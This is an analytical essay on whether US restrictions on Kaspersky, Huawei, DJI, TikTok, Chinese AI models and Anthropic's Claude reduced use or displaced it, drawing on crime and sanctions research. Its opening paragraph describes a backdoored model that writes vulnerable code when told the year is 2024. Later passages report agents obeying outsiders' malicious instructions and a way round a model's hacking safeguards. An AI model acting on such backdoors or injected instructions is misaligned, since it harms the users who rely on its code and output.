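In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Tests that gave the year only as 2023 would have missed it. Cotton likewise writes that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese models and that audits offer limited assurance.

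There is evidence of flaws in Chinese models, but not of deliberate backdoors. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported tests of DeepSeek's R1, using a copy it ran itself. About 19% of the code R1 wrote in response to ordinary requests had serious weaknesses, rising to 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of training on politically censored material than deliberate sabotage. Cotton cites a report from Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, for the stronger claim that Chinese models write worse code when the user is American. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it benefits from concern about such risks.

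In September 2025, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions from an outsider. Moving the model to an American server doesn't fix this weakness. But a company can limit what its agents are allowed to do, and the models the centre tested are now several versions old.

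In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. Gonzalez (2026) noted in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* that American AI companies have made the same accusation for years. The order on DeepSeek does not cite the accusation. If true, it is a reason to punish the Chinese companies or protect American ones, but it does not make the Chinese models more dangerous to use.

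Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to the order, accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of turning technology and trade into political issues, according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes a TechCrunch report. This objection is weak against the ban on DeepSeek's own service, since few governments would want their employees' questions stored in a rival country. It is stronger against the ban on models that run entirely on American servers, because the argument for that ban depends on what a model might contain.

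Some Americans object for commercial reasons. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, these developers or their allies approached the administration with an idea for banning open models. A ban would help the closed developers. Cotton wrote in his letter that a restriction on contractors would also create demand for American alternatives, much as the rules on Chinese drones have done for American drone makers.

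A company that gave up Chinese models would have few American open-weight models to replace them with. Axios called powerful American alternatives "limited at best". Three of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 16 November were American, and only one of those, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, appears to have been open-weight.

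## American restrictions on an American model maker: Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government used similar measures against one of its own leading AI companies. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models, which are closed and available only as a hosted service. The case is a cleaner test of procurement power than the Kaspersky or Huawei cases, because those companies were losing private customers who feared a foreign state, regardless of government rules, whereas hardly anybody thought Anthropic was spying for another country.

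### How a contract dispute became a security finding

In early 2026 the Pentagon had Claude in several systems, partly through Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic's contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

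Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports. Such a ban would have gone further than Section 889, which stops contractors from using Huawei's equipment but not from doing other business with Huawei. Taken literally, it would have stopped Google, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, from providing Anthropic with computing capacity.

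The formal order was much narrower. On 3 March Hegseth found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. He acted under the same 2018 Act as the Acronis order, but used a part that lets an agency head decide without the council. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the finding applied only to customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. That reading suited Anthropic, but the appeals court later described the scope similarly.

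The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude by letting the contract end and choosing another supplier. The designation added a rule for contractors, and the breadth of that rule matters a great deal.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from Pentagon contracts, and replacing Claude with a rival model would cost it $200,000 for its defence work alone or $3 million for the whole company. Under the formal order, it pays the $200,000 and its other departments can go on using Claude. Under Hegseth's announcement, it would have paid the $3 million to keep its contracts, and Anthropic would have lost all of the company's business instead of a small part. The announcement could therefore have cost Anthropic far more than its own Pentagon contract, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) valued at $200 million.

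### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin suspends the designation under the other law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
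| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin rules that the designation before her was illegal |
| 25 September | Washington | The judges uphold the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

Lin's first ruling blocked the attempt to make other companies cut ties with Anthropic. It left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, as Semafor reported in *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

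In August the judge who blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising it. She noted that officials had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The majority of a federal court in Washington thought the fear reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing things the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

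Katsas's concern is plausible. A company that forbids certain military uses could also train a model to refuse them, and a customer might not notice until it needed the model for one of them. But in February the Pentagon was willing to keep Claude if Anthropic changed a contract term, which would not have made it any harder for Anthropic to alter the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's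 Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Pentagon use fell while sales tripled

By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department statement quoted in Fortune (2026). In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, including in Maven, a military data system made by Palantir. The reported withdrawal was close to the September deadline and far quicker than the removal of Huawei's radios, but these are the Pentagon's claims and nobody has published an audit.

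Most of this decline is deterrence from the Pentagon's point of view, since the department would have been very unlikely to remove Claude entirely without the dispute. Some of it would have happened anyway, because the department had already signed up Google, OpenAI and xAI for its internal AI platform by January and later said it wanted to stop depending on one provider. There seems to be no comparable count for civilian agencies.

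Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million contract in one year, it would have been worth 1.4% of the February figure and 0.4% of the June one. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put companies and other organisations at about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 customers each spending over $1 million a year, so the growth cannot have come mainly from consumers. Some consumers did rally to the company. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store during the dispute, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

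The designation may have cost Anthropic sales outside government despite its rapid growth. Revenue more than tripled, from $14 billion to $47 billion, but if the designation drove away a tenth of commercial sales, revenue would otherwise have reached about $52 billion. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it may have replaced nervous defence suppliers with customers who wanted more capacity than it could sell them. In that case, its revenue would not show how many customers left.

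At least one investor, the venture firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in May.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to go public in October warned that the dispute could make customers delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and this one describes what might happen, so it is poor evidence that customers had left. Demands for extra protection are still a plausible harm that revenue would not show. For example, a defence supplier might keep Claude but insist on the right to cancel at short notice.

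A better test would compare Anthropic's customers that hold Pentagon contracts with similar customers that don't, before and after 27 February. The government publishes most of its contract awards, and Anthropic knows what each customer spends, so it could do this itself. Customers that stopped using Claude for work unrelated to defence would be the most interesting, because they would be over-complying with the formal order, which is what Hegseth's announcement seemed designed to produce. But the announcement stood for less than a week before the narrower finding came, so many companies may still have been getting legal advice.

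### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The second measure against Anthropic was an export control directive, unrelated to the Pentagon contract. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received the directive, which barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The directive was binding, though press accounts sometimes describe it as a request.

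Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, to be sure of complying. This went beyond the directive's wording, though the company could hardly have checked every user's nationality that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of getting round the safeguards that limit the model's use for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

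In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The directive was much more effective at stopping use than the other measures. It bound a single company that controlled every copy of the model, so it did not depend on users complying, and nobody could relabel the model. The customers who lost access had done nothing wrong and had a few hours' warning at most. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised buyers to consider who can switch a model off and how little notice they might get.

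Many Fable 5 users switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment on programmers who worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It looked at whether project owners accepted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Fable had scored 80.0% on a standard coding test and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%, but the stronger model did not get more work accepted.

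This suggests that most users had little reason to leave Anthropic altogether. But the study can't show how many did, because it covers only Claude Code and has no data on programmers after they switch to another company's tool. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it.

### Did the suspension push companies to Chinese models?

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* argues that the suspension made American companies fear losing their AI services without warning, which led more of them to adopt Chinese models. Its main evidence is that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May. But that total seems to cover all customers, not just American firms.

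The companies named in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* switched models to cut costs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi because its AI bills were too high. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told reporters that the switch saves the company millions.

The trend predated the suspension. American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, four months before the suspension, according to Quartz (2026).

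*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculated each developer's weekly share of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to models in June. The last two rows are sums of its figures for Chinese developers.

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
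| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The article concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but its figures also fit a simpler explanation, that customers of Chinese models tried a new Chinese model. The five Chinese developers together had about the same share at the end of June as at the start, so the other four lost about as much as GLM gained. The figures don't prove either explanation, because shares show only the net result of many movements. The article's zeros for GLM are also wrong, because its own daily figures put an older GLM model, GLM-5.1, at nearly 2% of traffic in the first week.

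The size of Anthropic's loss in traffic share depends on the starting point. The article measures it from the week of Fable 5's release, when customers were trying the new model, and finds a fall of 3.1 points. Measured from the week before, the fall is 1.5 points. Because the platform was growing, Anthropic's traffic was about a fifth higher in the last week of June than in the first.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension, so their effects are difficult to separate. If losing Fable 5 had sent customers to Chinese models, some should have turned to GLM-5.1 straight away. But on Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, below its daily average of 63 billion earlier in the month. On Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared, traffic to the two GLM models together jumped to 262 billion tokens. This suggests that the new model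 was the main cause of the increase. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may need more than one working day to change suppliers, and GLM-5.1 was a weaker substitute than GLM-5.2.

Showing that the suspension caused a shift to Chinese models would require records of individual customers. Suppose Chinese models' share of work rose from 30% to 45% among American companies that had used Fable 5, and from 30% to 42% among similar Anthropic customers that had not. The second group had the same access to GLM-5.2 and the same reasons to save money, so the suspension would account for about 3 of the 15 points. The suspension may also have frightened both groups, and comparing them with companies that had never relied on Anthropic could capture some of that effect.

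The return of Fable 5 is a limited test of whether the suspension changed customers' behaviour, because the terms of use changed too. Customers returning in July would be evidence that the suspension had driven them away, but those who stayed away may have disliked the new terms, which included a weekly limit on use and automatic transfer of coding tasks to Opus 4.8, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models' share of American companies' token use on the platform reached about 60% in July, compared with an earlier peak of 46%. Fable 5 was available again by then, so its absence can't explain that rise, though fear of another suspension could explain some of it.

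Spending data from a broader group of companies suggest a smaller shift. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that 6.1% of its customers that bought AI in July paid for platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the others still bought from OpenAI and Anthropic.

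## Why use fell in some cases and moved elsewhere in others

The Pentagon stopped using Claude while Anthropic's revenue tripled. Most of the other restrictions also affected the people they bound very differently from everyone else.

| Case | Instrument | Whom it bound | Fall among those bound | Change in total use | Main route of displacement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Removal order, German warning, sales prohibition | US agencies; nobody; the seller | Agencies: nearly complete, from a low base | Organisations connecting down 58% in the US and 64% worldwide in 2024 | Other antivirus products | Good on size, weak on cause |
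| Huawei and ZTE | Procurement exclusion, contractor rule, paid removal | Agencies, contractors, subsidised carriers | 42% of carriers' projects finished by June 2026; contractors unknown | World share of network equipment steady | Sales to buyers outside the rules | Good for carriers, none for contractors |
| DJI | Florida's removal order, funding ban, Covered List | Public agencies; makers of new models | Florida agencies: nearly complete | No count; probably still over half of US sales | Local money, copies under other names | Fair for Florida, weak nationally |
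| TikTok | Device bans, penalty on intermediaries | Staff; app stores and hosts | Off official phones, with gaps; offline for 14 hours | Up | Personal phones; Meta's apps during the shutdown | Good for the shutdown, weak for device bans |
| Hosted chatbots | Regulators' action in Italy and South Korea | OpenAI, DeepSeek | ChatGPT off for four weeks in Italy | Unknown | VPNs, websites, rival chatbots | Fair on output, poor on use |
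| Chinese open-weight models | Removal orders and a contractor rule against DeepSeek | Agencies, defence contractors | Unknown, probably from a low base | Up many times over | American hosts, products built on the models | Good on growth, none on agencies |
| Anthropic | Pentagon designation, export directive | The Pentagon and its suppliers; Anthropic | Complete, by the Pentagon's account; Fable 5 off for nearly three weeks | Revenue more than tripled | Rival suppliers, an older Claude model | Unaudited for the Pentagon, good for Fable 5 |

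Where anybody has checked, most of the people a rule bound complied sooner or later. Total use fell a long way only for Kaspersky.

Seven cases are too few to rank six explanations. Kaspersky had close substitutes, needed constant updates and came from a country that had just started a war, so the fall in its use fits almost any explanation. Cases that contradict an explanation are more informative.

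### Substitutes, and who pays for them

Good, cheap alternatives should make people readier to give up a product, but of these three cases only Kaspersky fits that pattern. Its customers could buy Norton or McAfee, or use Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows. An IBM article on Kaspersky's departure described built-in tools like Defender as gaining ground. Florida's police had no comparable drone at a comparable price, but they grounded their DJI fleets because the state required it. Americans kept using TikTok even though Instagram and YouTube offered free short videos throughout.

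The quality of substitutes therefore matters most when people are free to choose. Under an order, it determines how much the order hurts.

The second explanation is that compliance depends on funding. That was partly true of the small rural carriers while the FCC was short of money, but after full funding came, more than half of the projects still needed extra time. Florida contradicts the explanation, because agencies had to ground their drones before the state offered money for new ones. The lack of money had its effect afterwards, when Broward County could replace only a few of its drones. Funding seems to affect whether people can replace the old product more than whether they stop using it.

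### Switches, gatekeepers and ways round them

A maker can cut off users who depend on its updates or servers. Most of the American organisations that Bitsight had seen using Kaspersky stopped connecting within months, around the time the law ended their updates, while DJI's customers could keep flying the drones they had. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese scientists used AI writing tools anyway. To cut off some users and not others, a maker must be able to identify them. Anthropic avoided this difficulty in June 2026 by switching Fable 5 off for everybody.

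Control by a few intermediaries should also help a ban reduce use. Apple, Google, Oracle and Akamai together could have made TikTok almost unusable in the United States. But a university controls its own Wi-Fi completely, and blocking TikTok there mostly pushed students onto mobile data. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the intermediaries control every means of access than how many there are.

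Research on online piracy tests this directly. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of court orders that made Britain's main internet providers block piracy sites. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all.

- In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular site. Its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs, and did not use legal services any more than before.
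- In 2013 the providers blocked 19 sites, and in 2014 another 53. Piracy fell both times, and the affected users made 7% to 12% more use of paid legal services.

Danaher and colleagues think the outcome depends on how hard it is to find and learn to use another site. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 may find it easier to pay. In earlier studies they cite, closing Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself, raised film sales, whereas closing Kino.to, which only linked to files stored elsewhere, led to new linking sites.

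The TikTok bans differed in a similar way. India banned 59 Chinese apps at once, and use of Meta's apps rose a great deal. The American law named only ByteDance's apps, which left users free to try RedNote. The comparison is imperfect because someone who gives up piracy has to start paying, while a TikTok user can switch to a permitted app for free. Blocking should therefore push people towards permitted products more easily with TikTok than in the piracy study.

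Criminologists have long asked whether crime also moves when police make one place or method harder. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects, which had checked for this displacement 572 times. Some displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, which doesn't mean that 26% of the crime moved. In 27%, crime fell beyond the project's target as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

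The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* explains that displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other targets they know and what opportunities are nearby. Career criminals look for new targets, while casual ones often give up. Students seem to have split similarly when universities blocked TikTok. The Center also warns that displacement can go undetected if offenders move to places or crimes for which nobody has data.

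A large experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. Researchers and the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* reports that property crime moved to nearby streets and that the two measures together cut total crime by no more than 2% to 3%, though homicides and rapes may have fallen by 5%. The researchers suggest that police presence deters crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones.

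A company looking for the cheapest AI model is making a calculation, so Bogotá's property crime is probably the better guide to what it will do. Even that comparison may understate displacement, because a thief who moves to the next street commits another crime and may get caught, while a private company that moves from DeepSeek's own service to an American host breaks no rule by using either.

### Being seen and being believed

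Criminologists use "deterrence" for the effect of threatened punishment on behaviour. In a review of this research, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important factor, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues that the chance of getting caught matters more than how harsh the consequences are. He cites a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a short time in jail strongly encouraged people to pay overdue fines. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect.

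If the same holds for technology, restrictions should work best where outsiders can see who is using a product. TikTok's removal from the app stores fits this, since anyone with a phone could check whether the stores still carried it. Kaspersky's remaining American customers don't fit, because Bitsight could detect them from outside but the ban applied only to the seller. Visibility helps only if the party others can see is also the one that would be penalized.

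Public pressure can also backfire. Nagin notes that people may lose friends and social standing after an arrest, whatever the sentence, and a public letter from Congress can harm a company in a similar way. The letters to Airbnb and Cursor's maker gave other companies a reason to hide their use of Chinese models.

TikTok is also an unusually clean test of whether companies comply with a rule only when they believe the government will enforce it. The maximum fine never changed, but the hosts and app stores came back once the government promised not to collect it. Germany's warning against Kaspersky doesn't fit this explanation, because it carried no penalty and customers still left in large numbers.

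Companies and public agencies differ considerably from the people in the crime studies. A company has lawyers and can take seriously even a tiny chance of a ruinous fine, so the severity of a penalty may matter more to it than to a burglar. A Florida sheriff probably grounds drones because following state law is part of the job, regardless of how likely anyone is to check.

### Why some people give up more than the rule requires

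Retailers dropped Kaspersky in 2017 although the order bound only federal agencies. Banks and exporters have similarly gone further than economic sanctions require for years. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) describes how a company can refuse lawful business with a sanctioned customer, drop customers who are not under sanctions, or follow a country's sanctions when that country's law does not apply to it.

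Verdier thinks it is usually rational for companies to avoid more business than sanctions prohibit. It is often unclear exactly what a rule covers, officials can interpret it broadly, and a narrow rule may widen later. Checking every transaction is expensive, several countries' rules may apply at once, and few companies want the public to associate them with a government at war. Trying to do exactly what the rules allow can itself look like evasion. Foreign banks that removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages argued that they had already checked the payments, but many still paid large fines.

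Liability is a particular problem for intermediaries. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that the Commerce Department could hold FedEx liable for carrying controlled goods even if the company didn't know what was in the packages. A carrier in that position may have to refuse thousands of harmless packages to avoid a few illegal ones.

The threat of a ban can reduce trade more than the ban itself. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to study the sanctions that followed the first wave in March and April 2022. They looked at products that one country had sanctioned and others had not. If Japan had banned the export of a certain pump to Russia, for instance, South Korean sellers of the same pump might expect to be next. Trade in these products fell even where no ban ever came. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the later sanctions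 reduced Russia's imports by about $36 billion in 2022 and 2023, and that two thirds of the loss came from trade that was only under threat. The effect weakened over time, presumably because traders got better at guessing which bans would come. The two-thirds figure depends on how the researchers inferred which products seemed at risk.

Over-compliance and displacement can happen together. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, found that when the Commerce Department put a Chinese company on an export control list, the company's American suppliers were more likely to drop other Chinese customers too. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from some foreign ones.

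Use can move elsewhere even within one company. In *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) found that banks in Germany lent less to sanctioned countries while their foreign affiliates lent more. The difference was largest where controls were weakest. Affiliates in countries outside the main international body against money laundering increased their business in sanctioned countries by 95% relative to German banks in member countries, according to *Financial sanctions*, the researchers' summary in The Conversation. A multinational could similarly stop using a Chinese AI model in its American offices but keep using it in Singapore.

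The two lines of research are compatible because criminologists find that certainty about getting caught deters people, while the sanctions studies find that uncertainty about what a rule forbids deters them. For example, a bank that could earn $50,000 on a payment its lawyers think is legal may still refuse it if there is a 1% chance that the regulator will disagree and impose a $10 million fine.

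- If the regulator sees every payment, the expected loss is 1% × $10 million = $100,000, so the bank refuses.
- If the regulator sees one payment in ten, the expected loss is $10,000, so the bank accepts.

A vague rule therefore mainly frightens people who expect to be watched. Banks expect this because every payment leaves a record, and app stores expect it too. A caterer with an old Huawei router may not expect it, although the rule on contractors is vague and its penalties are heavy. The sanctions research is thus a better guide to large intermediaries than to ordinary users. Losing one customer among thousands also usually does a bank little harm, whereas a police department that gives up DJI drones may lose its whole fleet.

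### Warnings against bans

Umbelino and Olcott ended their study of Kaspersky by asking policymakers whether a warning or a ban works better. Their figures can't answer that question because Germany is a poor comparison group for the United States.

Use fell very sharply after Germany's warning about antivirus software. It helped that the software is fairly cheap to replace and that German company law turned the advice into a possible liability for directors, although the law on warnings does not regulate how companies should respond. Advice about DJI had much less visible effect. Homeland Security warned American industry about Chinese drones in 2019, and DJI still seems to have more than half of American sales. Switching drones costs far more than switching antivirus software, so warnings probably work best where following them is cheap. That conclusion rests on two cases, and the German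 one coincided with a war.

Unlike a warning, a sales ban ends the updates that make old software worth keeping and can push the seller to move its customers elsewhere, as Kaspersky did, including people who would probably never have read a warning. Nobody has shown that bans reduce use more than warnings overall.

### Purchase bans against penalties on intermediaries

Purchase bans and penalties on intermediaries fail in different ways. A purchase ban reaches few people and works slowly, but governments rarely have to withdraw one because it mainly burdens their own staff and suppliers. The federal exclusions of Kaspersky and Huawei, for example, have lasted for years.

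A penalty on intermediaries can reach a whole country overnight. TikTok's shutdown cut off 170 million users for 14 hours, a loss of at most 99 million days of use, equivalent to about 270,000 people each giving up the app for a year. Most purchase bans in the record affected far fewer people. But a president who enforces a penalty this broad angers millions of voters. Companies can foresee this, so they may be less likely to believe the threat when the audience is larger.

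India is the counterexample because it never relented, but it acted just after a deadly border clash and ordered the block directly instead of relying on fines. Control over intermediaries therefore reduces use across a whole population much more than a purchase ban does, if the government is willing to keep it up. A purchase ban combined with a removal order is enough to keep a product out of government systems, and the public need hardly notice.

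### Which products governments choose to restrict

All these comparisons are less reliable because governments often restrict products that buyers already distrust. The Pentagon, for example, had removed Kaspersky years before the 2017 order.

Suppose officials restrict four products that are losing 30% of their users a year and leave six stable products alone. Even if the restrictions have no effect, the four will have 30% fewer users after a year, while the six will have as many as before. Anyone who compares the two groups will credit the restrictions with the whole difference.

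A simple comparison can also understate the effect of restrictions. TikTok and Chinese AI models attracted official attention partly because so many people were starting to use them. If the restrictions slowed that growth a little, comparing these products with less popular ones would still make the restrictions look useless.

Buyers also leave foreign suppliers when no restriction requires it. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collected 22 announcements by European public bodies that were moving away from dominant software. Before 2020, these bodies mostly said they wanted to save money or avoid dependence on one supplier. Later, they more often cited "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own technology. A study of a European ban would need to exclude such moves from its estimate of the ban's effect. Sarkar gathered the cases from press coverage and public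 documents, so they show how the stated reasons changed but not how common such moves are.

Missing usage counts also distort the evidence. Governments have published little, and most of the useful numbers come from organisations that collected them for other reasons. Bitsight sells a way to detect Kaspersky, Meta needed evidence for a court case, and GitHub and OpenRouter record activity on their own platforms. The data are therefore most complete where outsiders can observe use, which is also where a threat of punishment should work best. They omit use that nobody can observe, such as contractors' use of Huawei equipment in their offices, and that use probably responds less.

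Products that narrowly escaped restriction might make a better comparison group. American officials approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List in 2025 but held off listing them, so researchers could compare those companies with similar ones that were listed. But news of the plan leaked, and Egorov and colleagues' results suggest that some customers would have left because of the threat alone.

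## What the record predicts for the spread of AI models

The earlier restrictions acted on products that somebody had to ship, repair or keep online. An open-weight model needs none of this once its developer has published it, so the earlier cases are an imperfect guide. Five differences matter most:

- Copying costs nothing. Customs officers left American shops short of DJI drones for most of 2025, but nobody can create a shortage of a file. Copies of Chinese models sit on public sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, and on file-sharing networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.
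- The model does not need its maker's servers. Kaspersky's software lost most of its value when the updates stopped, but a downloaded model works as well offline as it did on the first day.
- Versions that somebody has trained further can lose the original name, as Kimi did inside Cursor's Composer 2.
- Switching is quick. A developer who rents a model may only have to change a name in the settings, so giving up a restricted model is cheap, and so is going back to it.
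- New releases follow within months. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases by nine Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). That is about three a week, so a rule that names one version soon becomes outdated.

Open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run, and the strongest need servers with several expensive chips. If such a server costs $15,000 a month, the same money would buy 250 billion tokens from a host at about 6 cents per million, the estimated average price for open-weight models on OpenRouter in November 2026. A company whose agents make a million average-sized requests a month uses about a third of that many. Most companies will therefore find it cheaper to use a host, so a rule on hosts could reach much of American business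 use even though nobody can recall the model files.

### Five routes to a disfavoured model

| Route | Closest precedent | Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government systems | Kaspersky on federal networks | Open use ends within months; copies inside other products last for years | Audits that find agencies still using a banned model openly, or that search suppliers' products thoroughly and find none |
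| Contractors | Section 889 and Huawei equipment | Nearly all certify that they comply; large firms drop the models, small ones barely check | Many firms report a banned model, or large defence suppliers use it as much as similar firms without contracts |
| American cloud hosts | App stores and TikTok | Little fall without a penalty; with a credible one, the largest hosts withdraw the models within weeks | The largest hosts keep the models under a penalty they expect the government to enforce |
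| Downloaded weights | DJI drones already in service | Existing copies keep running; fewer people start | Companies delete their own copies as fast as others stop renting |
| Buyers abroad | Huawei's network equipment | Little change | A listed developer loses foreign users much faster than similar unlisted ones |

Models will be harder to find in government systems than Kaspersky's software was. Expanse could look for traffic to Kaspersky's servers, but a DeepSeek model running on an American server inside a supplier's product does not contact any server in China. If auditors report finding no such models, it may be because they had no way to detect them.

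The Homeland Security order also names only DeepSeek. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A civilian agency that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would comply with the order. A count of DeepSeek use alone would then show a fall, even if the agency used Chinese models as much as before.

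The prediction for contractors can be tested in 2027. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which DJI is challenging in court. From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include anything a listed company produced or developed (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*). Taken literally, this covers an American product built on Alibaba's Qwen, though the detailed rules may narrow it.

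Over-compliance may already have begun. Kobes and colleagues advise contractors that the AI ban in the 2026 defence act applies to every company on the list, including Alibaba. The provision bans AI only from DeepSeek and related companies, and leaves decisions about other developers to the Secretary. If that narrower reading is right, a contractor that follows the advice will give up Alibaba's Qwen models about a year before it has to.

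Contractors should find replacing AI models easier than replacing Huawei's radios. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warn in a joint report that replacing models inside other products can take months. That is probably true for a company that has trained a model further and built its products around it, but not for one that rents access to a model. As with Huawei equipment, the certificates will not show how much changed. Card payments to AI companies, matched with the government's published contract awards, would be better evidence.

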